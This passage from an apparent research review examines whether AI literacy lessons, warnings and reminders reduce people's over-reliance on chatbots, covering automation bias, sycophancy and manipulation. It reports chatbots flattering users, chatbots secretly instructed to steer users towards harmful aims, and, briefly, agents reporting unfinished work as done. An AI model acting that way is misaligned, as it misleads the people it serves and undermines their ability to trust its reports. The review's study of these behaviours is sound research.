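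Clerc and colleagues also left out 46 of the 162 pupils who began the study: 27 who attended the workshop but missed the test, and 19 who did not finish all six problems. If the absentees were weaker pupils, leaving them out would make the workshop group look better than it should, although weak pupils in the other classes may also have missed the test.

The comparison group had no lesson, so the benefit may have come from two hours of supervised practice with a chatbot rather than from learning about its faults. Most pupils used GPT-4o mini, and some used the even older GPT-3.5-turbo. A current chatbot might notice the missing information and ask for it. The researchers did not test the pupils again later.

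### A four-minute text in Estonia

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) randomly assigned pupils in their final year of school to read one of two texts. Both described what ChatGPT is and what it does well. The longer one also covered word prediction, good prompts, hallucination and overconfidence, with screenshots of real mistakes. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text and 0.9 minutes on the shorter one. The analysis included 36 pupils, 19 of whom had read the longer text.

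The pupils then tried eight maths puzzles written for children about five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of a solution by ChatGPT, and four of the solutions were wrong. Pupils could use ChatGPT's answer or reject it and choose from four others.

The pupils who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1%, a statistically significant difference (p = .025). On average, they rejected 0.3 more of the four wrong answers and 0.7 more of the four right answers than the other group did.

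Some of the mistakes were obvious. In one solution, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils accepted its answer. In another, the puzzle gave the ages of four people as 3, 8, 12 and 14, but ChatGPT's working included an age of 6, and 21 pupils accepted the answer. Puppart and Aru think that people prefer to save mental effort, and that a confident, ready-made solution makes this easy.

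Rejecting a wrong answer seldom helped either. Pupils in the two groups did so 69 times but then chose the right answer only 22 times, or 32%, when guessing among four options would give 25%. Pupils who rejected a right answer always lost the point, because the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the remaining options. The average pupil solved 3.5 of the eight puzzles, fewer than the four they would have solved by accepting every answer from ChatGPT.

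Puppart and Aru doubt that the text simply put pupils off ChatGPT, because a general aversion should also have reduced acceptance of wrong answers. The sample of 36 pupils is too small to support that conclusion. Their averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect on acceptance of wrong answers that runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. If the text had made pupils 12 points more likely to reject any answer, right or wrong, both main results would be unsurprising.

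### Why the two results differ

Sample size accounts for part of the difference. The Estonian confidence interval easily includes a fall of 15 points, which is the size of the French effect on bad prompts. The Estonian experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably, so it is weak evidence that teaching about errors fails. It does show that a short text may have a drawback that a teacher might not have expected.

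The two tests also required different abilities. A pupil can spot an underspecified prompt in any subject by asking "have I told it everything it needs?" To find the wrong step in a maths solution, the pupil has to work through much of the puzzle. Clerc and colleagues also asked pupils to judge whether the chatbot's replies were correct, and workshop pupils' judgements depended more on whether the prompt had been good. But the study deliberately left out some skills, including checking facts against other sources, noticing flattery and deciding not to use AI, so a school can't assume that the French workshop would teach pupils to catch invented references.

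Practice is probably the most important difference. French pupils rehearsed a routine and then had a chance to use it with a live chatbot. Estonian pupils read three tips: ask the same question several times, ask for the reasoning, and look up facts elsewhere. None of these tips helped with the test material, a screenshot of a maths solution that already showed its reasoning. The Estonian experiment therefore tested only whether reading about errors makes people more alert to them.

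The French workshop was also about 35 times as long as the extra reading in Estonia. But length can't be the whole explanation, because a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake in a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel, which Puppart and Aru cite. That experiment tested university students with a simulated AI system instead of a real chatbot.

### When rejecting more answers does harm

A course can easily make people reject more wrong answers by making them reject more answers overall, right or wrong. Suppose a pupil answers 100 questions with an AI that gets 90 of them right. Without the AI, the pupil would get 60% right. Whenever the pupil rejects the AI's answer, they work out their own.

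| What the pupil does | Right answers taken from the AI | Right answers worked out alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Rejects 30 answers at random | 63 | 18 | 81 |
| Rejects 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 5 of the 90 right ones | 85 | 7.8 | about 93 |

The pupil who rejects answers at random catches three of the AI's errors on average but loses nine marks by doing so. A test that counted only how many wrong answers the pupil accepted would show an improvement, from ten to seven. The third pupil is an excellent judge of the AI's answers but gains only three marks as a result.

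The general rule depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the number of wrong answers the pupil rejects, *r* the number of right answers they reject, and *s* their chance of getting a rejected question right alone. Each wrong answer rejected gains *s* marks on average, and each right answer rejected loses 1 − *s*. Rejection therefore pays when

*s* × *e* > (1 − *s*) × *r*

To do better than accepting everything, a pupil who gets 60% of the rejected questions right must catch more than two errors for every three right answers they reject. The third pupil in the table is well above that ratio, catching eight errors and rejecting five right answers. But if that pupil got only 32% of the rejected questions right, as the Estonian pupils did after rejecting a wrong answer, the total would be 89, slightly worse than accepting everything.

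Random distrust also does more harm as models improve. With an AI that is right 98 times out of 100, rejecting 30 answers at random lowers the score by more than 11 marks. Experimenters often make half of the AI's answers wrong, because they would otherwise need a very long test to observe enough errors. This makes distrust look much more useful than it would be with a good current chatbot.

People sometimes do worse because they reject correct AI advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied advice from an AI that combines several types of data and was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, or 30.5% in total. They therefore rejected 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, which shows some ability to tell the two apart. Yet they chose correctly whether to follow the AI in only about 64% of trials,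 and would have reached 75% by always following it. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students taking a quiz with ChatGPT, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly in 14.6% of cases, but followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in only 4.1%.

Checking an answer differs from rejecting it, so none of this is an argument against checking. Suppose the first pupil looks up 30 of the AI's answers, picked at random, in a source that is right 95% of the time, and always uses the source's answer. The total would rise to 91.5 on average. That is a small gain for 30 searches, but it is better than losing nine marks, and it would be larger if the pupil chose the 30 answers well. A course should therefore teach people what to do after they become suspicious, as the French workshop did with its follow-up questions.

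### Teaching people where a model fails

People could better choose which answers to check if they knew a model's specific weaknesses. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examine a way to teach people these weaknesses. Researchers look for types of question that a model often gets wrong, describe each type in plain words, and teach users not to use the model for those questions. For example, a user might learn not to rely on it for linear equations with one unknown.

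Two numbers indicate whether a weakness is worth teaching:

- **Coverage** is the share of all the model's errors that belong to this type of question. A warning with low coverage prevents few mistakes.
- **Error ratio** is the number of wrong answers to this type of question divided by the number of right ones. A warning with a low error ratio mostly makes people avoid good answers.

A category such as "difficult problems" might have high coverage but a low error ratio, which would make the warning too vague to use. Stringham and colleagues therefore set a minimum error ratio of 0.5, which means at least one wrong answer in three. They applied it to school maths problems sorted into 49 skills. GPT-3.5-turbo had five skills above the threshold, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%, so a user who learned that weakness would still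 have no warning of about eight in nine errors. The best current models make fewer errors still, so users may soon have little to gain from learning lists of weak topics, at least for school maths.

An earlier attempt at the method, by Mozannar and colleagues in 2023, taught people the weaknesses of GPT-3.5-turbo, but the teaching did not help them answer more questions correctly with the model. Stringham and colleagues suspected that this was partly the wrong measure, because someone may know that the model is unreliable on a subject and still use its answer for lack of a better one. They instead asked 20 people to decide, for each of 20 multiple-choice questions, whether they would use the AI. After learning about the model's strengths and weaknesses, they saw the same questions again, and 18 of the 20 participants made better decisions. The effect was large by the usual threshold of 0.8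 (Cohen's *d* = 0.88).

The results varied a lot by subject. For questions about global facts, the share of good decisions rose from 13% to 87%. For moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%, and for machine learning from 50% to 8%. Stringham and colleagues think people applied the descriptions to questions they didn't fit. Any list of weaknesses carries this risk. For example, a pupil who has learned that chatbots miscount objects in pictures may start to distrust their arithmetic.

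This is encouraging but weak evidence. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because the researchers could not get reliable answers from people recruited online. Those without a graduate-level background in computer science gained more, which suggests that ordinary users might benefit at least as much. Predicting errors is the right test of a person's mental model of the AI, while the number of questions they answered correctly with the AI's help shows whether that mental model helped them.

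*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* reports a randomised trial that taught a similar kind of selectivity about health advice. Some participants saw a short animation or a set of images about which health questions are riskier to ask ChatGPT. They were then less willing than a comparison group to ask it to interpret test results or diagnose symptoms, but about as willing to ask lower-risk questions. This is a better pattern than the Estonian one because participants were more cautious only about the riskier questions. However, the trial measured what people intended to ask, and someone worried about a symptom may well ask anyway. It also did not test whether people would recognise a bad answer.

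### Training and wrong medical advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, who know their subject and have strong reasons to be careful. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT alongside their usual resources. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

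Physicians who had received 20 hours of training still did worse when given flawed recommendations. Those with error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large as the averages suggest.

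Every participant had received the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly or much worse. The gap between the two groups also combines automation bias with the effect of having no correct advice on three of the six cases. Even a physician who caught every error might have scored lower than a colleague who received correct advice on all six. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects.

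Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, compared people's answers before and after they had access to AI. They gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a case to diagnose. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups reported being more influenced by the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was an improvement.

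This exercise had no comparison group without the lecture either. Still, blanket distrust looks unattractive, since a lecture that persuaded everyone to ignore the chatbot would have protected 26 students but left 65 worse off. The students who had done worst on their own gained the most from the AI's advice, and were probably the least able to judge it.

### What literacy scores leave out

Most evaluations of AI teaching do not observe anyone using AI. *The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026), a meta-analysis, combined 57 results from 16 articles about school classes. The average effect on AI literacy was *g* = 0.892 (95% confidence interval 0.548 to 1.236), where *g* is the difference in scores divided by the spread of scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average taught pupil would do better than about 81% of untaught pupils. This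 is a very large effect for a school subject, and good evidence that AI classes raise scores on measures of AI literacy.

A knowledge test is much weaker evidence of checking than of knowledge, because a pupil can define hallucination correctly and still copy an invented reference that evening. Clerc and colleagues compared pupils' questionnaire answers with their work on the science problems and found almost no correlation between their final scores and their views of AI, including whether they thought they knew ChatGPT's limits (*r* = .01). The questionnaire asked about attitudes and perceptions, so a knowledge test might have predicted scores better. But a school that surveyed its pupils after the French workshop would have seen very little change and might have cancelled the workshop, even though pupils were asking twice as many follow-up questions.

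In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards than a comparison group did, but trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* that the evidence that teachers' courses work comes mostly from self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews, which don't show much about what teachers do later.

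### Reminders and feedback

The clearest reduction in acceptance of wrong answers came from an experiment that included no lesson. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, randomly divided 342 Chinese undergraduates into three equal groups to work on reasoning and information-evaluation tasks. One group worked alone. The other two gave a first answer, discussed the task with ChatGPT for up to three turns and then gave a final answer. One of these groups also received a brief prompt to reflect on their thinking just before the final answer.

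Students accepted 62.4% of ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations without the reflection prompt and 39.7% with it. ChatGPT was about equally accurate in both groups. Ren reports that the prompt helped students tell useful advice from misleading advice without making them reject everything. Students in the reflection group also judged more accurately how much the AI had influenced them.

Timing may explain why Ren's prompt worked better than the Estonian text. Pupils in Estonia read their warning before the puzzles, and then took an average of 1.56 minutes to decide whether to use ChatGPT's answer, no longer than the 1.64 minutes in the other group. Ren's students had to stop and think at the moment when they might have accepted a wrong answer. But ordinary chatbots don't prompt people to reflect, and the experiment did not test whether students would keep reflecting once the prompt was gone.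 A school could build such a step into its own software. With other software, pupils would have to learn to reflect without being prompted, which takes practice.

People might also learn from experience by noticing how often a chatbot is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with difficult two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. People who answered without help were right only 47% of the time, slightly below chance. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much participants still relied on it.

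When participants learned the right answer after every conversation, they came to trust the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong still persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right. Trust started high and fell only when participants had evidence of mistakes. An assistant that is always wrong is an artificial test case, and one that is wrong 2% of the time would be much harder to detect.

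This result counts against the idea that young people will learn to judge chatbots just by using them, since they rarely find out which answers were wrong. Teachers can easily give that feedback in class, for example by having pupils mark a set of chatbot answers "accept", "check" or "reject" and then telling them which answers were right.

It is still unknown how long any improvement would last. Puppart and Aru's pupils finished the experiment in about 24 minutes, and Clerc and colleagues waited only two days. These experiments also don't show whether practice with one type of AI failure protects people against another, a question Komissarov raises. A pupil who has learned to spot invented facts might be no better at noticing that a chatbot has praised a bad idea.

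## Experiments on flattery, deception and supervising machines

Looking things up will expose a court case that a chatbot invented, but it helps much less when the chatbot praises a bad plan, presents only one side of a question, or has been right so often that its user has stopped reading closely. Researchers have tested whether warnings and lessons protect people in these situations. None of the experiments below involved school pupils, so applying the results to classrooms involves some guesswork.

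### What flattering advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all by writers the forum had voted to be in the wrong. On average, eleven leading models affirmed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases. In one case described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable", a reply in which a fact check would find little to correct.

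Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions.

After the live conversation, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where confidence in being right rose by between 43% and 62% and willingness to make amends fell by between 21% and 28%. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those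 who had read flattery.

People also preferred the chatbot that flattered them. They rated the quality of its replies 9% to 15% higher, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "honest".

These experiments compare flattery only with criticism, not with ordinary advice or no advice. The researchers tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite. In the live experiment, nobody established who had been at fault, so a participant who became surer of being right was not necessarily mistaken.

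Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group without AI and found less alarming results. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to another person. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have been without it. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to flatter more, this convergence weakened, but people still ended up no further apart than those without AI. Of 249 researchers who had made predictions about the result, 82% expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

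Conlon and Schwardmann argue that slanted advice still contains information, and that people who expect a slant can allow for it. If a friend praises everything you cook, you learn that "quite nice" probably means she didn't like it much. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, which fits this explanation, though they may differ from occasional users in other ways.

Both sets of results can be right, because an investor can learn new facts from a chatbot, whereas a chatbot asked about a quarrel has only one side's account. Cheng and colleagues' findings are probably the better guide to personal advice, which is also the advice teenagers are least likely to have someone else check.

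People can allow for flattery only if they notice it. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, had 24 students repair faulty machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one that went along with their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The students did worse with the agreeable chatbot, but they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference. The study was small, but the task was realistic and the flattery took the form of agreement rather than compliments. People are better at noticing flattery when a researcher asks them to look for it. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated prepared replies about conflicts at work and at home, and gave the more fawning replies higher sycophancy scores. A lesson could perhaps teach people to make a habit of asking themselves whether a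 reply is flattering them.

PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports experiments in which people tended to see flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. One experiment tested the two parts of flattery separately, validation and a one-sided choice of facts. The one-sided facts were the main reason people's attitudes became more extreme and more certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Pupils who have learned to spot compliments are therefore looking for the less harmful part of flattery.

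### Warnings and lessons about flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warning labels, the simplest remedy, on 2,610 adults. Everyone talked to a flattering chatbot about a real conflict, and some saw a banner above the conversation throughout. One banner stated only that the chatbot was AI and not human. Another added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A third also mentioned harm to relationships and wellbeing.

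The first banner had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. This matters for schools because the OECD and European Commission's framework strongly emphasises that AI is not human. Cheng and colleagues had similarly found that people trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but that it influenced them just as much.

The two banners about flattery slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again. They did not reliably change how strongly people felt they were in the right or whether they intended to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may offer "a false sense of protection".

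A small benefit is still possible. The strongest banner reduced people's sense of being right by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.20 to an increase of 0.02. That interval includes a reduction of 0.15, which the researchers had decided in advance would be large enough to matter. The effects on trust were not much bigger, at 0.11 to 0.18.

Results from the earlier live experiment imply that ratings of being right had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If the same was true here, the banner reduced the rating by very roughly 0.15 points, a seventh of the one point that flattery had added. At the most favourable end of the interval, it would have removed a third. So the banner may reduce the effect of flattery, but most of that effect would remain.

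Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations relevant to teachers. The influence may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and the banners did not change that feeling. People also readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. A general warning to a class about "users" might fail for the same reason.

Training might work better than a banner. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) gave 60 adults a series of imaginary survival situations. In each one, participants ranked the most useful items, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final version. Halfway through, everyone watched a short video that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general prompting tips, while the other learned to keep assumptions out of their prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence.

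When participants had received the specific training, the chatbot was much less likely to put their wrong items in the same positions as they had. But it still included those items about as often, and the group's final rankings were no more accurate than the other group's. The experiment was small, and it tested only the additional advice because both groups had heard about sycophancy.

It also showed that the more wrong items participants had in their first ranking, the more wrong items the chatbot recommended. Koyuturk and colleagues think this may be partly because words already in the conversation make the same words more likely in the reply, even without any tendency to please. If so, pasting in a ranking influences the answer even when the user asks for blunt criticism, which is another reason to get the chatbot's own answer first.

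Dubois, Ududec and colleagues tested a related habit in *Ask don't tell* and found that models flatter less when the user's input is a question. Asking "Should I leave my course?" is therefore better than saying "I've decided to leave my course." Advice like this has an advantage over a warning because it improves the reply itself, while a warning relies on the reader to resist the flattery.

### Chatbots with a hidden aim

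Lessons on deepfakes teach people to recognise forged content, but a chatbot can mislead people without forging anything, by steering a conversation towards a hidden aim. Three recent experiments gave chatbots such an aim and tested ways of protecting people.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice. The chatbot was secretly instructed to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky decisions for those who asked about money. Among the half who had no protection, views moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the chatbot's hidden aim, and participants rated it 5.0 out of 7 on average for good intentions. The other half saw a notice after the third reply, then labels on every manipulative message, and could request an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim. Their views moved 3.3 points, or 78%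 less.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a much simpler method. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot tried to change people's minds about housing policy or another political topic. Some participants first read four sentences saying that chatbots make mistakes, can be "prompted" to persuade, and may present information selectively. This warning cut the chatbot's influence by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Adding which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference.

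Only one of the three experiments tested a lesson. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, the role-play about how developers train a language model, 274 adults later used a chatbot that asked for a donation to charity, tried to get money for no stated cause, or promoted particular hotels. People who had done the role-play had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than those who had watched a video on the history of AI. If the chatbot would otherwise persuade half of its users, it would instead persuade about 37%. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = .045), and the lesson included examples of manipulation, so learning about training may not explain the whole effect. The experiment is still some of the best evidence that explaining causes can change what people do.

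| Experiment | Protection | Trust | Influence on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Banner about flattery | Fell slightly | No reliable change |
| Orchinik and Rand | Four-sentence warning | No significant change | Fell by about half |
| *Train Yourself as an LLM* | Role-play lesson | Fell equally with and without the lesson | Odds of persuasion fell by 42% |
| Smith and colleagues | Live labels | Fell sharply | Fell by 78% |

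For the results in the trust column, some researchers asked about trust in the particular chatbot and others about trust in AI in general. Even so, a school that measured only its pupils' trust in AI could easily misjudge whether a lesson had protected them.

The warning about persuasion probably worked better than the one about flattery because it supported what people already wanted to believe. The political chatbot usually argued against the participant's own view, so the warning gave people a reason to keep that view. People who accepted the warning about flattery had to give up a pleasant conclusion.

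In all three experiments on hidden aims, the chatbot was trying to steer people. Most chatbots in everyday use have no such instructions, and a warning that makes people resist an honest chatbot does harm. Orchinik and Rand recognise this and call for research on whether warnings also weaken useful persuasion. There is a hint of this effect in the role-play, which reduced the number of people who gave to charity as well as the number who paid the chatbot with no cause. However, among those who paid, people who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity ($72 on average, compared with $63) and less to the other chatbot ($43, compared with $61).

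The live labels protected people best, but they depended on unusual access to the chatbot. Before each reply, it had to write a plan stating its tactic and aim, and the labels came from that plan. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify tactics from the text of 100 replies. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and an AI classifier barely agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). If specialists disagree about which replies are manipulative, teenagers will find it hard to learn to spot each trick. It is more realistic to teach them to ask what the other side would say.

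People who saw the labels often pushed back on what the chatbot said, but they seldom questioned why it might be saying it. About 28% of their messages disputed its claims, and 24% tried to change how it responded, for instance by asking for other options. Fewer than 5% questioned its motives, and about 1% asked for sources or proof. About 40% continued the conversation without resistance.

None of these experiments covers an agent that reports unfinished work as done. Unlike a person with a political opinion, a user who reads "all tests passed" usually has no competing view to defend. The four-sentence warning might not help that user, because it is about chatbots prompted to persuade.

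### Why people stop checking

Psychologists studied automation bias in cockpits and hospitals long before chatbots existed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises that research's distinction between errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. With a chatbot, copying a false date is an error of commission, and failing to notice that a contract summary left out the cancellation fee is an error of omission. Fact-checking exercises mostly train people to avoid errors of commission.

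*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey explained automation bias by how people divide their attention. Checking a machine takes attention away from other work, so people are especially likely to skip it when they are busy. On this account, a supervisor who knows all about automation bias can still show it under a heavy workload.

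Checking is harder to sustain when errors are rare. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), an AI that helped pathologists diagnose lung samples was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. Suppose an AI that fills in invoices has the same error rate, and the person checking them sometimes notices something slightly odd, which is three times as common on wrong invoices as on right ones. If a missed error costs ten times as much as a second look, a second look is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 10%. Noticing something odd raises that chance to only about 7%, so the checker would save money on average by not looking again.

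If half the invoices were wrong, an odd detail would raise the chance of an error to 75%, and the checker should look again. With an error rate of 2.3%, the same detail raises the chance to only about 7%, so a sensible checker moves on. This decision is right about 14 times in 15, but the remaining errors get through even though nobody was lazy. A long run of right answers then further weakens the habit of checking.

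This is a problem for training, because people who practise in a class where half the chatbot's answers are wrong will soon lose their suspicion when they use a good current system. One remedy is to plant errors. If a manager secretly replaced five in every 100 invoices with wrong ones, the error rate would rise to about 7%, and an invoice with an odd detail would have a 19% chance of being wrong. A second look would then be worthwhile again, provided that someone counted the planted errors and told the checker which ones they had missed.

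Expertise and motivation seem to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed the bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. Pupils doing homework are probably more like the online workers than the experts.

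Experts still make these mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, a wrong estimate from the AI led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above 25%. In another 29, the AI led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

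The effect of training on professionals' automation bias is harder to establish, because the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had no untrained group for comparison. There is clearer evidence that changing how people work can reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Explanations from the AI can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it only when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A teacher can use both findings by having pupils write down their own answer before they see the AI's, and by choosing tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as equations, where pupils can substitute the solution back in.

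In these experiments, people judge one item at a time. Supervising an agent on a long task is probably harder, because the person also has to decide when to check its work.

### Better lessons or better systems

Weak results from training have two plausible explanations, which lead to different policies. One is that the lessons were too short or of the wrong kind. A banner teaches very little, and the adults who ranked survival items had only two videos. Komissarov, who wants learners to experience AI failures for themselves, would expect little from either. Cheng and colleagues also see a role for AI literacy programmes that draw attention to sycophancy. Four sentences worked against political persuasion, which suggests that people can learn something useful very quickly.

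The other explanation is that lessons give users work that belongs to developers and regulators. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that a flattering chatbot can mislead even a perfectly rational user. If so, education has limits, at least in the long conversations the paper covers.

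Changing the system also protects people who will never take a course. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. According to Bo and colleagues, the company blamed a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Withdrawing the update protected all users at once, including those who had given thumbs-up ratings.

Companies may not reduce flattery further without pressure. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will reduce it, because users prefer it, and they propose that regulators require behavioural audits before a model's release. Conlon and Schwardmann are more optimistic about the market. They tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more flattery, and their participants found an extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. These findings are compatible if people like moderate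 flattery, since companies would then have no reason to increase it and little reason to reduce it.

For flattery, the evidence favours changing the system, because the banners barely reduced its influence and trained users got no better results. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models could present several perspectives, or ask questions before offering an opinion. For political persuasion, a short warning is easy to add and effective enough to use now, though its effect on honest advice needs testing. For supervision, the EU's AI Act will rely partly on awareness, by requiring that people overseeing high-risk systems can remain aware of automation bias. Having them decide before they see the AI's answer would probably help more, and an employer can build that step into the software.

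Users will still need education as systems improve. If people think a chatbot is biased when it disagrees with them, a company that makes its product more candid may lose customers to one that doesn't. Pupils who have compared a flattering reply with an honest one, and seen which led to the better essay, may be more willing to use the honest chatbot.

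## What surveys, tests and records of use show about learners

Most chatbot users will never take part in an experiment, but researchers can learn what they believe and do by surveying them, testing them or reading their conversations. In surveys, however, people describe their own habits inaccurately. Tests can reward knowledge that nobody applies, and conversations don't show what users knew beforehand or did next.

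### What people think a chatbot does

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults about AI. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the data they released. He found that 86% of respondents knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text, but far fewer knew how. Asked what an AI is doing when it responds, they chose as follows:

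- 45% thought it was looking up the exact answer in a database.
- 28% chose the right answer, that it is "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned".
- 21% thought it was following a script of prewritten responses.
- 6% thought a person in the background was writing each answer.

Regular users of AI did no better than everyone else. Of these users, 27% chose the right answer and 44% chose the database. Random guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time.

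Someone who imagines a chatbot as a database will expect it to find the answer or report that there isn't one, and to give the same answer every time. The model that gave three different birthdays for one man would surprise them. But many chatbots now search the web before they reply, so a respondent who had watched one do this had a fair reason to choose "looking up". The question doesn't distinguish that respondent from one who believes chatbots draw on a store of verified answers.

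The question about training has a similar problem. Only 39% of respondents knew that AI learned to write by reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written rules for it and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. That last answer was marked wrong, but developers do employ people to write and rate sample answers, and training on such ratings is the main source of flattery. A respondent who chose it might understand flattery more easily than one who chose the answer marked correct.

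Mishra also reports that only 51% understood that AI systems make things up. The question seems to have tested the word "hallucination", since 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a restaurant but doesn't know the word could easily get this wrong, so the result is a poor estimate of how many people expect AI systems to invent facts.

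Mishra finds it surprising that non-users did slightly better on this question than users, 52% to 49%. The sample had roughly 690 people who used chatbots at least sometimes and 970 who had never used one. With groups that size, a gap of up to about five points could easily be due to chance.

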